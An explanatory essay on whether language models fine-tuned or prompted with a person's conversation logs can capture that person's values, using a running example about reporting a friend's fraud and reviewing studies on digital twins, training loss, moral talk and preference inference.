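# Whether language models trained on conversation logs can model individuals' values

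## What it means to model a person's values

A language model, a computer program that predicts text, can produce answers in a person's place if it is given enough material from that person. Researchers call a model set up this way a digital twin. The material may be survey answers, an interview, or a conversation log, which is a stored record of the person's exchanges with other people or a chatbot. A twin can resemble the person in some ways and not in others. A resemblance in values is probably the hardest to check, because a log contains only what the person said, and their values have to be inferred from it.

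Suppose a developer trains a model on ten years of Maria's messages. Someone asks the model whether Maria would report her close friend Daniel, who has been padding invoices at the charity where they both volunteer. The model generates the reply "ugh. I'd talk to him first, but if he didn't pay it back, yes, I'd report him."

The wording may be right, since Maria does greet bad news with "ugh" and write in short clauses. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for digital twins, groups this kind of likeness under "linguistic expression" and divides it into word choice, tone and sentence structure.

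The reply may also get facts about Maria right, such as that she and Daniel met at school or that her parents once lost money to a dishonest accountant. The model only has to recover these from the log.

Her stance is the position she takes on this one matter in this context. Here, she would report Daniel after a warning. A stance has strength as well as direction. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) counts how strongly a person would hold a view as a separate part of speaking for them, alongside the view itself and the style.

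A person's stance rests on values and reasoning. Maria might report Daniel because she thinks donors she has never met deserve fair treatment, because the law requires it, or because her own signature is on the accounts. Any of these reasons would produce the same message. But if her signature were not on the accounts, she may well keep quiet if her motive was to protect herself, and would still report him if she cared about the donors. A model that had the right stance but the wrong reason would fail on this altered case.

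Researchers differ on where to draw these lines. Du and colleagues group opinion, memory and reasoning under "mindset coherence" and do not score values separately. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) do separate value from stance, giving the example that someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. They also point out that one person can express the same disagreement as "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" another, so a reply can miss the wording but get the stance right. It is easier to overlook the reverse error, in which a model could imitate Maria's wording perfectly ("ugh, no, he's my friend") but be wrong about what she would do.

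A model can correctly predict what Maria would do without consistently following the values she would endorse. If Maria tends to cover for friends and regret it afterwards, a model that acts on accurate predictions of her behavior will cover for Daniel.

How a model needs to resemble a person depends on its use. Social scientists and market researchers want stand-ins for survey respondents. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can question a model repeatedly without tiring it, even about situations that might harm a real participant. It also mentions software agents that would negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf, and people who want to talk to a copy of themselves to reflect. Some families hope to preserve something of a relative who has died. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values,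 a good model of one person's values could guide a system that acts for that person. Yun and colleagues call alignment with individuals an open challenge, since values vary between people, depend on context and are not directly observable. A memorial might need only the person's wording and facts about them, but an agent negotiating for Maria needs her values to respond to offers that her log never mentions.

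### Values, beliefs and preferences

Everyday speech blurs the differences between values, beliefs and preferences. Yun and colleagues define a value as what someone deems important, a belief as what someone takes to be true, and a preference as what someone picks over something else. For example, Maria values charities treating their donors fairly, believes that Daniel inflated the invoices, and prefers to ring Daniel before she rings the treasurer.

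The most widely used account of values in psychology comes from Shalom Schwartz, who defines them as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Schwartz (2022) stresses that values form an order of priority, and that the order matters because almost any action serves some values at the cost of others. He also holds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when two values they cherish pull in different directions. If that is right, a long log of untroubled small talk may contain rather little about the ranking, and a single hard decision could be worth more than months of it. (Schwartz himself classes values as a kind of belief, namely a belief about how important a goal is. The narrower use of "belief", for what a person holds true about the world, is more convenient here.)

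Schwartz's theory began with ten values in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range into 19. The values are arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values are usually compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides usually conflict. For example, it is hard to seek excitement and put safety first in the same act. Four broad regions cover most of the circle: concern for others, self-interest, openness to change, and conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition.

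Maria's problem involves at least three of Schwartz's 19 values. Being a reliable friend falls under benevolence–dependability, fairness to strangers under universalism–concern, and obedience to the law under conformity–rules. Dependability and concern are adjacent on the circle. Both are commitments to other people's welfare, but dependability applies to people close to her and concern applies to everybody. Daniel's fraud is awkward for Maria because it brings these two values into conflict, and knowing only that she "cares about people" would not be enough to predict what she does.

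Researchers measure the 19 values with a questionnaire of 57 items, three for each value, described in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022). Each item is one sentence about what matters to an imaginary person. One item in the 2012 version reads, "It is important to him to follow rules even when no one is watching." The respondent rates how similar this person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire never uses the word "values", because people may never have put theirs into words. People tend to think it looks good to find values important, so most of the useful differences lie at the upper end of the scale. The designers therefore made four of the six options express some similarity and only two express dissimilarity.

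Each value's score comes from its three ratings. Analysts often first subtract the respondent's average over all 57 items, because a person who answers 5 to everything has revealed no priorities. The result is a profile of 19 numbers, which a researcher can compare with the profile a model gives for the same person. The profile is still a self-report, and a person can rate the rule-follower "very much like me" but often break rules.

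### How a model comes to answer as a particular person

Given a stretch of text, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "yes, I'd report", the token "him" might get 60 per cent and "it" 25 per cent, with thousands of others sharing the rest. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

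The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that are set during training. At each point in an enormous collection of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The procedure does not refer to values. A model may come to encode something about what people care about if that improves its predictions, but whether it does so for a particular person is an empirical question.

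Next-utterance prediction narrows this task to a single speaker. Given the conversation so far, the model must produce what Maria says next. Developers can get a model to do this in three main ways.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The developer puts Maria's data before the question, with an instruction to answer as she would, and the model continues from there. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from a long-running German household survey and tried two prompt formats, one with a prose summary of each person and the other with the person's earlier questions and answers laid out as a past dialogue. The prompts can be very long. Peng and colleagues gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters. They describe these twins as "trained" on the answers, a common usage that can mislead because the answers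 were only in the prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer trains an existing model further on examples from the log, each pairing a conversation with the reply Maria sent, so that her exact words become more probable. If she wrote "bad idea", training raises the probability of that phrase. It doesn't count "not a good start" as a match, although the stance is the same.

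Reinforcement learning replaces the word-by-word comparison with a score. The model writes several replies to the same message, a scorer grades them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the better-graded replies more likely. The scorer can be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model. What the model learns depends on what the score rewards. If replies are graded on how well they match Maria's tone, the model will learn her tone. It could in principle learn her values the same way, but a scorer that has only her real reply must first infer her values from it, and may infer the wrong ones.

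Developers often combine the three. Many twins start from a general chatbot that has already had both kinds of training, so their answers reflect both the person's data and habits the chatbot's developer trained into it.

### Three yardsticks

Say a twin matches 72 of Maria's 100 answers to a survey. That number means little on its own.

Maria's own inconsistency may explain some of the 28 per cent of answers the twin misses. If researchers ask her the same questions two weeks later, she will not repeat every answer. The share she repeats is her self-consistency. Studies often divide the twin's score by this figure and treat 1.0 as the ceiling. If Maria's self-consistency is 80 per cent, the twin scores 72/80, or 0.90.

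A person's self-consistency is only a rough limit on how accurately a model can predict their answers. Suppose Maria answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, at random, whenever anyone asks. Two of her answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts yes will match her 80 per cent of the time because it doesn't reproduce the random variation in her answers.

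There is also a floor, the population-average guess, which is the score from giving everyone the typical answer. It can be surprisingly high. If typical answers match Maria's 68 times out of 100, the same division gives them 0.85. That makes the twin's 0.90 much less impressive, because only the 0.05 difference can reflect anything the twin has picked up about Maria herself. Peng and colleagues make related comparisons with random answers, the same language model given no personal information, and the model given only demographic facts such as age, education and political party. The model without personal information is a slightly different test from the true population average, because its answers reflect the model's estimate of what is typical, which may be wrong.

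A model can score well on average error without distinguishing between people. Suppose five people rate the item about following rules, and their answers are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A model that answers 3 for everyone is wrong by one point for two people and exactly right for the other three, so its average error is 0.4. Peng and colleagues convert such errors into an accuracy score by dividing the average error by the width of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. The scale from 1 to 6 is five points wide, so the model scores 1 − 0.4/5 = 0.92.

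Correlation across people is the yardstick that catches this. For a single question, it measures whether the people who gave higher answers are also the people for whom the model gave higher answers. It runs from −1, where the pattern is exactly reversed, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1. Here are four sets of guesses for the same five people:

| Model's answers | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
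|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 0.92 | undefined; often counted as 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 |

The model in the third row swaps the people who care most and least about following rules, yet it gets a better accuracy score than the model in the last row, which ranks everyone correctly but rates each person one point too low. Evaluating a model therefore requires measuring both its accuracy and whether it ranks people in the right order.

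Some studies correlate a twin's answers with one person's answers across many questions. That correlation can be high even when the model knows nothing about the person, because nearly everyone rates certain items high and others low, and a model can match this pattern by giving typical answers. Peng and colleagues instead correlate across people within each question, which is a stricter test of whether a twin has captured what distinguishes one person from others.

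Adding random variation also doesn't fix a twin whose answers stay too close to the average. The answers would spread out as much as human answers do, but the wrong people would end up at the extremes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes two tasks: estimating the typical answer for people with a given profile, and reproducing the real ways in which individuals depart from it. Maria's age, job and politics may help a lot with the first task, but the information for the second has to come from her ten years of messages.

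## What a model learns from predicting a person's next message

To train a model on Maria's ten years of messages, a developer exports them as a file that lists the sender, time and text of each one. The developer removes duplicates, forwarded links and the app's notices, then divides the rest into conversations, usually at long gaps between messages. Each message Maria sent becomes a target, which the model has to produce, and everything before it in that conversation becomes the context.

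Suppose Daniel asks "can you cover for me friday", Maria writes "what's friday", Daniel says he has a hospital appointment, and Maria writes "ok course". A model learning to predict Maria's messages gets two training examples from this exchange. In the first, it predicts "what's friday" from Daniel's request. In the second, it predicts "ok course" from all three earlier messages, including Maria's own question. Daniel's messages are used only as context.

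In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to conversations between people and chatbots. Chatbot developers normally train on the chatbot's side of a conversation, but Naous and colleagues trained on the human's side. A conversation with K human turns gives K + 1 examples, because the model also has to learn to end the conversation by producing a special marker after the chatbot's last reply. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes a twin trained with context that includes tokens for the timing and rhythm of the person's speech as well as the words.

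Training then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimise this sum:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{i,t} \mid c_i,\, x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,t-1})$$

Here c_i is the context of example i, and x_{i,t} is the t-th token of Maria's actual reply. The model gives that token a probability, p_θ, based on the context and the earlier tokens in the reply. The sum is the loss, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

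If the model gives "him" a probability of 60 per cent and Maria writes "him", that token adds −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, to the loss. If she writes "it", and the model gives "it" 25 per cent, the token adds 1.39 nats. A token adds nothing if the model gives it a probability of 100 per cent.

### How little values weigh in the loss

Suppose Maria wrote 10,000 tokens in a short log, and a trained model's loss averages 2 nats per token, or 20,000 nats in total. Suppose also that 20 of those tokens depend on one of her values, such as the "yes" or "no" she sends when someone asks whether she would report a friend. A model with an accurate picture of her values predicts these 20 tokens with near certainty. A second model has no information about her values but predicts every other token equally well. It gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats, higher on each of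 the 20 tokens. The total difference is about 14 nats in 20,000, or 0.07 per cent.

The example is invented, but 2 nats a token is realistic. Naous and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Their larger model, with 8 billion weights, had a perplexity of 7.42 on conversations from a collection they had not used in training, which corresponds to a loss of 2.0 nats per token. If the loss of a model with that score increased by 14 nats per 10,000 tokens, its perplexity would rise to 7.43.

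Counting only 20 tokens for a log with 20 moral decisions is reasonable, even though each reply runs to several words. A model that ignores the person's values makes most of its extra prediction error on the token where the decision becomes clear. After "yes, I'd", it can predict the rest of the sentence about as well as any other model.

Habits of style come up far more often than values do. Ten thousand tokens might make 800 messages. If Maria starts every one in lower case, a model that gives even odds to upper and lower case loses 0.69 nats per message. The total is about 550 nats, or 40 times what it loses by ignoring her values. A developer who compared two models by loss alone could easily tell which had learned her lower-case habit, but would have trouble telling which had learned her values. In *HumanLM*, Wu and colleagues matched real replies more closely by training on the states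 behind them than by training on the words.

Prompting involves no training loss, but instructions can also emphasize style over values. *YNTP-100* (2025), a benchmark built from the conversations of 100 people, includes a prompt that asks the model to observe the person's "tone, attitude, values" and other cues. Its examples are pronouns, brevity, formality, message length and punctuation, followed by another reminder about length.

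The 0.07 per cent figure understates the pressure on a model to learn values. Much of the 20,000 nats is loss that no model could remove, because Maria could easily have written something else and nothing in the context determines which message she would write. Training can reduce only the rest. If 19,000 of the nats are irreducible, the values account for 14 of the other 1,000, or 1.4 per cent. That share is still small, but it grows as the model learns the easier patterns and fewer other savings remain.

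### The argument that good enough prediction needs values

The size of the share doesn't matter for a perfect predictor, which would have to save those 14 nats too. A model's expected loss is the inherent unpredictability of Maria's messages plus a penalty for differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which is zero only if they match exactly. If Maria's values change what she writes, a model that contains no information about them has a penalty above zero. So with enough data, a large enough model and thorough enough training, the best predictor has to contain something that affects its predictions the way her values affect her messages.

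That would help with a real log only if, among other things, Maria's values affected what she wrote in the logged conversations. If protecting herself and caring about donors always led her to send the same messages, a model that represented the wrong motive for her would have exactly the same loss as a model that represented the right one.

There would also have to be enough informative cases. If there are only 20, a large model can reduce its loss by memorising the answers without learning anything that connects them. Developers check for memorising by holding back part of the log as a test, but a tenth of the log would contain only about two of the 20 cases, too few to show whether the model has learned more than the answers.

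The mathematical guarantee covers only conversations like those in the log, and the developer may mean to use the model on other kinds. If nobody ever told Maria about a fraud, two models could predict her log equally well and still make completely different predictions about Daniel.

Even if all this held, the model would have captured whatever drives Maria's speech, including the habits she regrets.

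The argument is more promising if the model doesn't have to infer Maria's values from her log alone. A language model has already trained on text by an enormous number of people, and it may have learned which commitments tend to occur together. For example, people who go out of their way to be fair to strangers may also tend to object when a friend jumps a queue. Her log would then only need to show which of these patterns fits her, and a few dozen revealing messages might be enough. This would work only if the model had already learned the patterns and fine-tuning on a person's replies selected the right one instead of just adjusting the wording.

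### What people have got out of personal text

The blog post *The Logistics Gap* is a detailed but informal case report on fine-tuning models on one pair of people's private messages. It was not peer reviewed and has no comparison models. The blogger started with about 46,000 texts that the two had exchanged and kept 32,574 of them. The blogger then used supervised fine-tuning to train two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, one to answer as each person. The two models had five thirty-turn conversations with each other, each starting from a different opening line.

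Within fifteen turns, every conversation turned into arrangements to meet, talk of sleep, or repetition. When one opened with "I'm so stressed about work lately", the reply suggested getting some sleep, and the exchange soon became a contest over who was nicer. In another, which began with dinner plans, the models kept generating messages that said they were at the door or out by the car. The blogger concludes that people text mostly to coordinate, and that the parts of a friendship that would reveal a personality happen in person or on the phone.

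That is consistent with how the loss is calculated, since the models reproduced what made up most of the log. But they did not do well on style either. In a check against 50 real messages, the length of the models' messages was within 5 per cent of the real figure, but emoji fell from 6 per cent to zero and exclamation marks from 8 per cent to zero. This may be because a model that favours likely tokens tends to drop uncommon ones.

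The set-up probably made the collapse worse, because each model's odd replies became the other's context and errors could compound. Small models are also prone to loops anyway. Nobody asked either model a serious question about something its person cared about and compared the answer with that person's own. The report is decent evidence about what a text log contains, but much weaker evidence about what the models had learned of the two people's values.

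The post lists other hobbyists with similar stories. Edward Donner fine-tuned a model on 240,000 of his messages, and in early versions his simulated colleagues kept rescheduling meetings. He later got better results by changing the prompts and the data format, so the method caused some of the problem. Alessandro Romano's model, trained on five years of chats full of gaming appointments, would answer unrelated messages with just a time.

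The problem can persist even when the training data includes essays as well as everyday messages. *Longitudinal Persona Modeling*, a blog post by sumukshashidhar, describes fine-tuning a model on about five years of the blogger's own emails, texts, blog posts and tweets. The blogger found that the model struggled with basic assumptions and foundational values, which the blogger rarely writes out, and with opinions that vary by audience or have changed over the years. The post contains no measurements, so it is hard to know how badly the model did.

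In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, on about 3 million tokens of published philosophy by Daniel Dennett, who wrote mainly about minds and consciousness. Such writing is very different from a text log. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, put the same questions to the model and kept its first four answers to each. Then 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly. Experts on his work were right 51 per cent of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48 per cent. Ordinary participants did little better than chance.

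GPT-3, which is now several generations old, produced answers that experts mistook for Dennett's nearly half the time. His books argue for positions on almost every page, so far more of the loss depends on what he thought than it would in Maria's texts. GPT-3's original training data probably also included Dennett's ideas. But the test measured whether an answer looked like his, and some of the model's answers misstated his views. An expert can be fooled by a well-written paragraph that Dennett would have rejected, so the result is good evidence that the model matched his manner and subject matter, but weaker evidence that it matched his views.

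The gap between experts and ordinary participants also shows how much the results depend on the judge. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a party-style game for testing clones built from a person's private messages. The questioner must know that person personally. Each round has a set topic, partly to prevent questions that only test a shared memory, such as what the questioner gave the person for their birthday.

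### Training on many people's turns

A single person's log may be too small to train on, and pooling many people's logs is one way to get more data. Naous and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT by users in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates, they trained on 343,951 conversations, which gave just over a million examples. They put each user's conversations entirely in either the training set or the test set, so they tested the model only on people whose conversations it hadn't been trained on.

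People usually simulate a user by telling a chatbot to act like one, but the trained model was much more lifelike. An AI-text detector gave its opening messages an 80 per cent chance of being human on average, compared with 90 per cent for real users and 3 per cent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, playing a user. The trained model was also far better at ending a conversation at the right point, whereas chatbots playing users rarely ended one at all.

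The trained model also learned some things beyond wording. Naous and colleagues had an assistant say it was unsure of an answer and propose a different topic. The trained model stuck to its original question 95 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o. Nobody had labelled persistence in the data. The model acquired it by predicting the messages of people who wanted something and kept asking for it, which is modest evidence that a model can learn what drives speech by predicting it.

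When Naous and colleagues gave the model a one-line summary of what the user wanted, its perplexity on unfamiliar conversations fell from 14.92 to 7.42, which is a reduction in loss of about 0.7 nats per token. Knowing a value reduced the loss by the same amount per token in Maria's example, but only on 20 tokens, whereas this reduction is averaged over all of them. A goal such as debugging a program affects nearly every word a user types, while a value like fairness may not show in their messages for weeks. The reduction is also somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation, including the messages the model then had to predict. Some of the benefit must come from knowing the topic.

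The model learned how users in general behave, including how persistent a typical user is, but not how any particular individual behaves. Naous and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune it further to simulate particular groups, and that this would take less data than starting from scratch. They also found that their training worked better on a raw language model than on one already turned into a chatbot. This matters for twins because many of them start from a chatbot.

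### Predicting what a reply will do

Another way to keep wording from outweighing everything else is to remove it from what the model has to predict. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict what a person's next remark would do in the conversation, such as give advice, ask a question or reveal a feeling. The replies "bad idea" and "not a good start" would then count as the same prediction.

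Fourteen people wore smartwatches that recorded their conversations for 7 to 10 days, producing more than 1,000 hours of speech, or 9,901 utterances after cleaning. Without changing any model weights, the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to search each person's history for rules with an exception, such as that the person tends to deflect when an authority figure challenges them, but not when a peer does. The system counted evidence for and against each rule, and for each new remark it gave the model only the rules that applied to the situation.

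A second language model, GPT-5, scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for how well it described what the person went on to say:

| What the model received besides the current conversation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.463 |
| The person's full history, up to the last 500,000 characters | 0.502 |
| The rules drawn from the person's history | 0.597 |
| Rules drawn from a different participant's history | 0.460 |

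The paper describes the improvement from 0.463 to 0.597 as 28.9 per cent, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase is 0.134. As the bottom row shows, another participant's rules did not improve the score, so the gain from a person's own rules comes from something specific to that person, not from a longer or more detailed prompt. The full history helped little, and more raw history barely changed the score, whereas the rules became more useful as data accumulated. Maria's ten years of messages might therefore do little for a twin if the developer just pastes them into a prompt.

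The study included only fourteen people, and for one of them the rules made predictions worse. Language models wrote the predictions, described the real remarks and gave the scores, so they could share blind spots. However, forty human raters also compared the methods on 200 cases, and they ranked the rules first in 43 per cent, against 24 per cent for the full history. The study doesn't report how consistent the participants themselves were, so it is unclear how close 0.597 is to the best possible score.

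The participants also read through their rules and flagged 114 that described behaviour they wanted to change. On the 912 occasions when the system judged that one of these applied, the score rose to 0.858, against 0.607 with no history. Those occasions favour the method because it had a relevant rule for each of them. One participant tended to agree with their supervisor and hold back their own ideas, and wanted to stop. When the supervisor asked if anything looked wrong, the model without history predicted that the participant would speak up. The model with the rules correctly predicted that they would go along with the plan, so a twin built this way would have repeated the habit.

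### When training reaches past the words

Two experiments suggest that fine-tuning on someone's replies can teach a model more than wording, at least when every training example shows the same tendency. This matters because a model that learned only wording would be unlikely to capture the person's values.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, worked from a theory in cognitive therapy. It holds that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained only on the reactions would acquire the rest.

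The researchers used GPT-4o to write six sets of about 343 short first-person replies to everyday situations, such as a late bus. Each set was written as if by someone with one belief about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these. All six sets used the same situations and questions, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, separately on each set.

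The researchers tested the result with a questionnaire written by clinicians, which had 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. They counted the reply whose tokens had the highest average probability as the model's choice, and training had adjusted nearly the same quantity. They included only kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as why an event had happened or what the person would do next. Before training, models chose any given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

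Emotionally neutral replies to the same situations did not produce this shift, and neither a generally gloomier or more cheerful tone nor similar wording was enough to explain it. The effect also appeared in tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" replies chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones.

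This is the best evidence here that training on a person's replies could teach a model the beliefs behind them, and the training used only a few hundred examples. The result also fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a pattern the model already has. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest that models trained on human text may have partly learned how beliefs organise what people say and do.

These experiments still differ greatly from Maria's log. They involved beliefs about the self, such as "I am incapable", rather than values. Every reply in a set came from a single belief, while a real person's messages come from many beliefs and moods at once. When the researchers replaced some replies with ones from another belief, the effect became less specific to the target, more so than when they used neutral replies. The replies were also synthetic, and the researchers did not compare the results with a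 real person's answers.

To see how far one model's choice of reply depended on the situation, the researchers subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had mostly raised the model's scores for certain kinds of statement, whatever the situation. This is a further weakness, and it matters for values in particular because their influence should depend on the situation. Maria's sense of fairness, for example, ought to come up when someone is cheating and not when she is choosing a sofa.

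In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements covering 20 values that closely follow Schwartz's list. They had three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights rate each statement's importance from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned each model on its own ratings, after setting the ratings for one chosen value very low. The target in every example was a single digit, so unlike Maria's log, the training data contained only answers about values.

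On new statements about the chosen value, ratings fell by about 2 points on average (2.03, 2.24 and 1.87 in the three models). Ratings for the other values moved by only 0.1 to 0.2. The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with its central value and the verdicts to expect from someone who cared about that value a lot and from someone who cared about it a little. The researchers measured how much probability moved towards the low-commitment verdict after training.

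| Change in judgement, in percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values, weighted average | 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 5.4 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Universalism–concern | 5.2 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | −1.5 | −7.2 | 0.4 |
| Security–personal | 5.3 | 34.4 | −6.4 |

The two values that conflict for Maria over Daniel, dependability and concern, shifted in the intended direction in all three models, but the shifts varied widely in size and most were small outside Qwen. Interpersonal conformity hardly changed, which Nie and colleagues attribute to a content mismatch. Their training statements for it were about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, while the Reddit posts involved difficult family relationships. The dependability statements were about keeping promises to friends, which was closer to the subject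 of the posts in that category. Training seems to have carried over best to situations like those in the training statements, which falls short of teaching a value that applies everywhere.

The researchers also had the models play 134 text adventure games that record harmful and power-seeking choices. With ratings set to discourage power-seeking, Qwen's power-seeking score fell by about a fifth, and its score for harm to other characters fell by nearly half. Qwen started out much worse than the other two models on both measures, so it had more room to improve. Falcon barely changed under any setting.

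Falcon's results suggest that more questionnaire items are not an adequate test of a twin fine-tuned on Maria's questionnaire answers. Falcon's ratings for personal security fell by 2.2 points on new statements, more than those of either other model, but its verdicts on the Reddit posts moved 6.4 points in the wrong direction. A twin could rate financial safety exactly as Maria does and still misjudge whether she would lend a friend money.

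## Why the same words can come from different values

Better training alone would not capture Maria's values, because even a complete record of what she says may not reveal what she cares about. A program can also predict a person accurately without sharing any of that person's values.

### What people leave out of their messages

Most talk has little to do with right and wrong. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) gave 542 people in the United States a recorder that captured snippets of sound at random through the day. Trained students read 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7 per cent of them. Software found it in 2.2 per cent of Facebook posts by a different group. Another 581 people estimated, on average, that 21.5 per cent of their own conversation touched on morality.

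Those figures are not quite comparable, because a conversation that touches on morality once may also yield several snippets that don't. But the 4.7 per cent is also generous as a measure of what a developer could use. The students counted "I love you too sweet pea" as moral content, under care, and a remark about something disgusting under degradation. Neither would help anyone work out whether Maria puts friends before strangers. (Schwartz's circle does cover more than morality, so her messages about holidays and job offers may say something about excitement and security.)

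Moral events seem to be more common in people's lives than in their conversations. Atari and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who questioned participants repeatedly over several days. In 28.9 per cent of episodes, participants reported having done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about something moral or immoral. Atari and colleagues point out that the questioning may have inflated this number.

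Maria also chooses whom to tell. She might talk through the Daniel problem with her sister on the phone, send the treasurer two careful lines, and say nothing to Daniel. Some people take such problems to strangers. For *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) collected 369,161 posts from the Reddit forum that Nie and colleagues used for their test, and found that obligations within relationships were the most frequent subject. A developer would want to see conflicts of this kind. But people post there to have strangers judge them, so they probably favour disputes in which both sides have a case, and may describe them in a way that suits themselves. The posts also wouldn't appear in a log of private messages.

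Other choices leave no text. Suppose that over ten years Maria has ten chances to report a friend's wrongdoing. She reports nine of the friends if she cares most about fairness, but three if she cares most about avoiding trouble. Either way, she texts her sister only about the friends she reported, so every case in the log ends with a report. A developer could tell which value matters most to her only by knowing how many chances she had, and the log omits the ones she passed up. Another ten years of messages wouldn't help, because she would still leave those chances out.

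### One pattern of behaviour, many possible motives

Now suppose the log left nothing out. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation could work out what that person wants.

Their model of a person has two parts. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Together they produce the policy, p(R) = π, which is what the person does in each situation and is all the observer sees.

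Say the observer knows that Maria covers for friends who pad invoices and reports strangers who do the same. Here are five explanations that fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What Maria wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To protect her friends, even at the donors' expense | She chooses sensibly |
| To treat everyone by the same rule | She chooses sensibly with strangers but loses her nerve with friends |
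| Nothing | She follows fixed habits that ignore her wants |
| To do exactly what she already does | She takes whichever action satisfies her most at that moment |
| To see her friends exposed and strangers get away with it | She always picks the action that serves her wants worst |

The general proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour, so every reward function fits. More data would not help, because the observer already knows what Maria would do in every situation. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

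When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any explanation of Maria has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The explanation that she wants nothing and follows fixed habits consists of that program plus a line or two. It is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, so we can't reject it for being too complex.

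The last explanation in the table shows a different failure. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, since the two reversals cancel. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description, so if the sensible Maria who protects her friends is a simple explanation, the incompetent Maria who wants to harm them is about as simple.

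Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the odd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. This is the weakest part of their case. A realistic account of wants and planning might be long and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. The same reasoning would also seem to count against physics, since "laws" that merely list every event in history fit the evidence too, yet this hasn't been much of an obstacle for physicists. But the trick with the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

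### Assumptions that narrow the field

Nobody who knew Maria would think she was trying to harm her friends and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't have come from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. Even quite weak ones can rule out several explanations of Maria's behaviour. If we assume that people generally choose actions that serve their aims, we can reject the explanation that she is trying to harm her friends and failing. If we also assume that people want something beyond repeating their own habits, we can reject two more.

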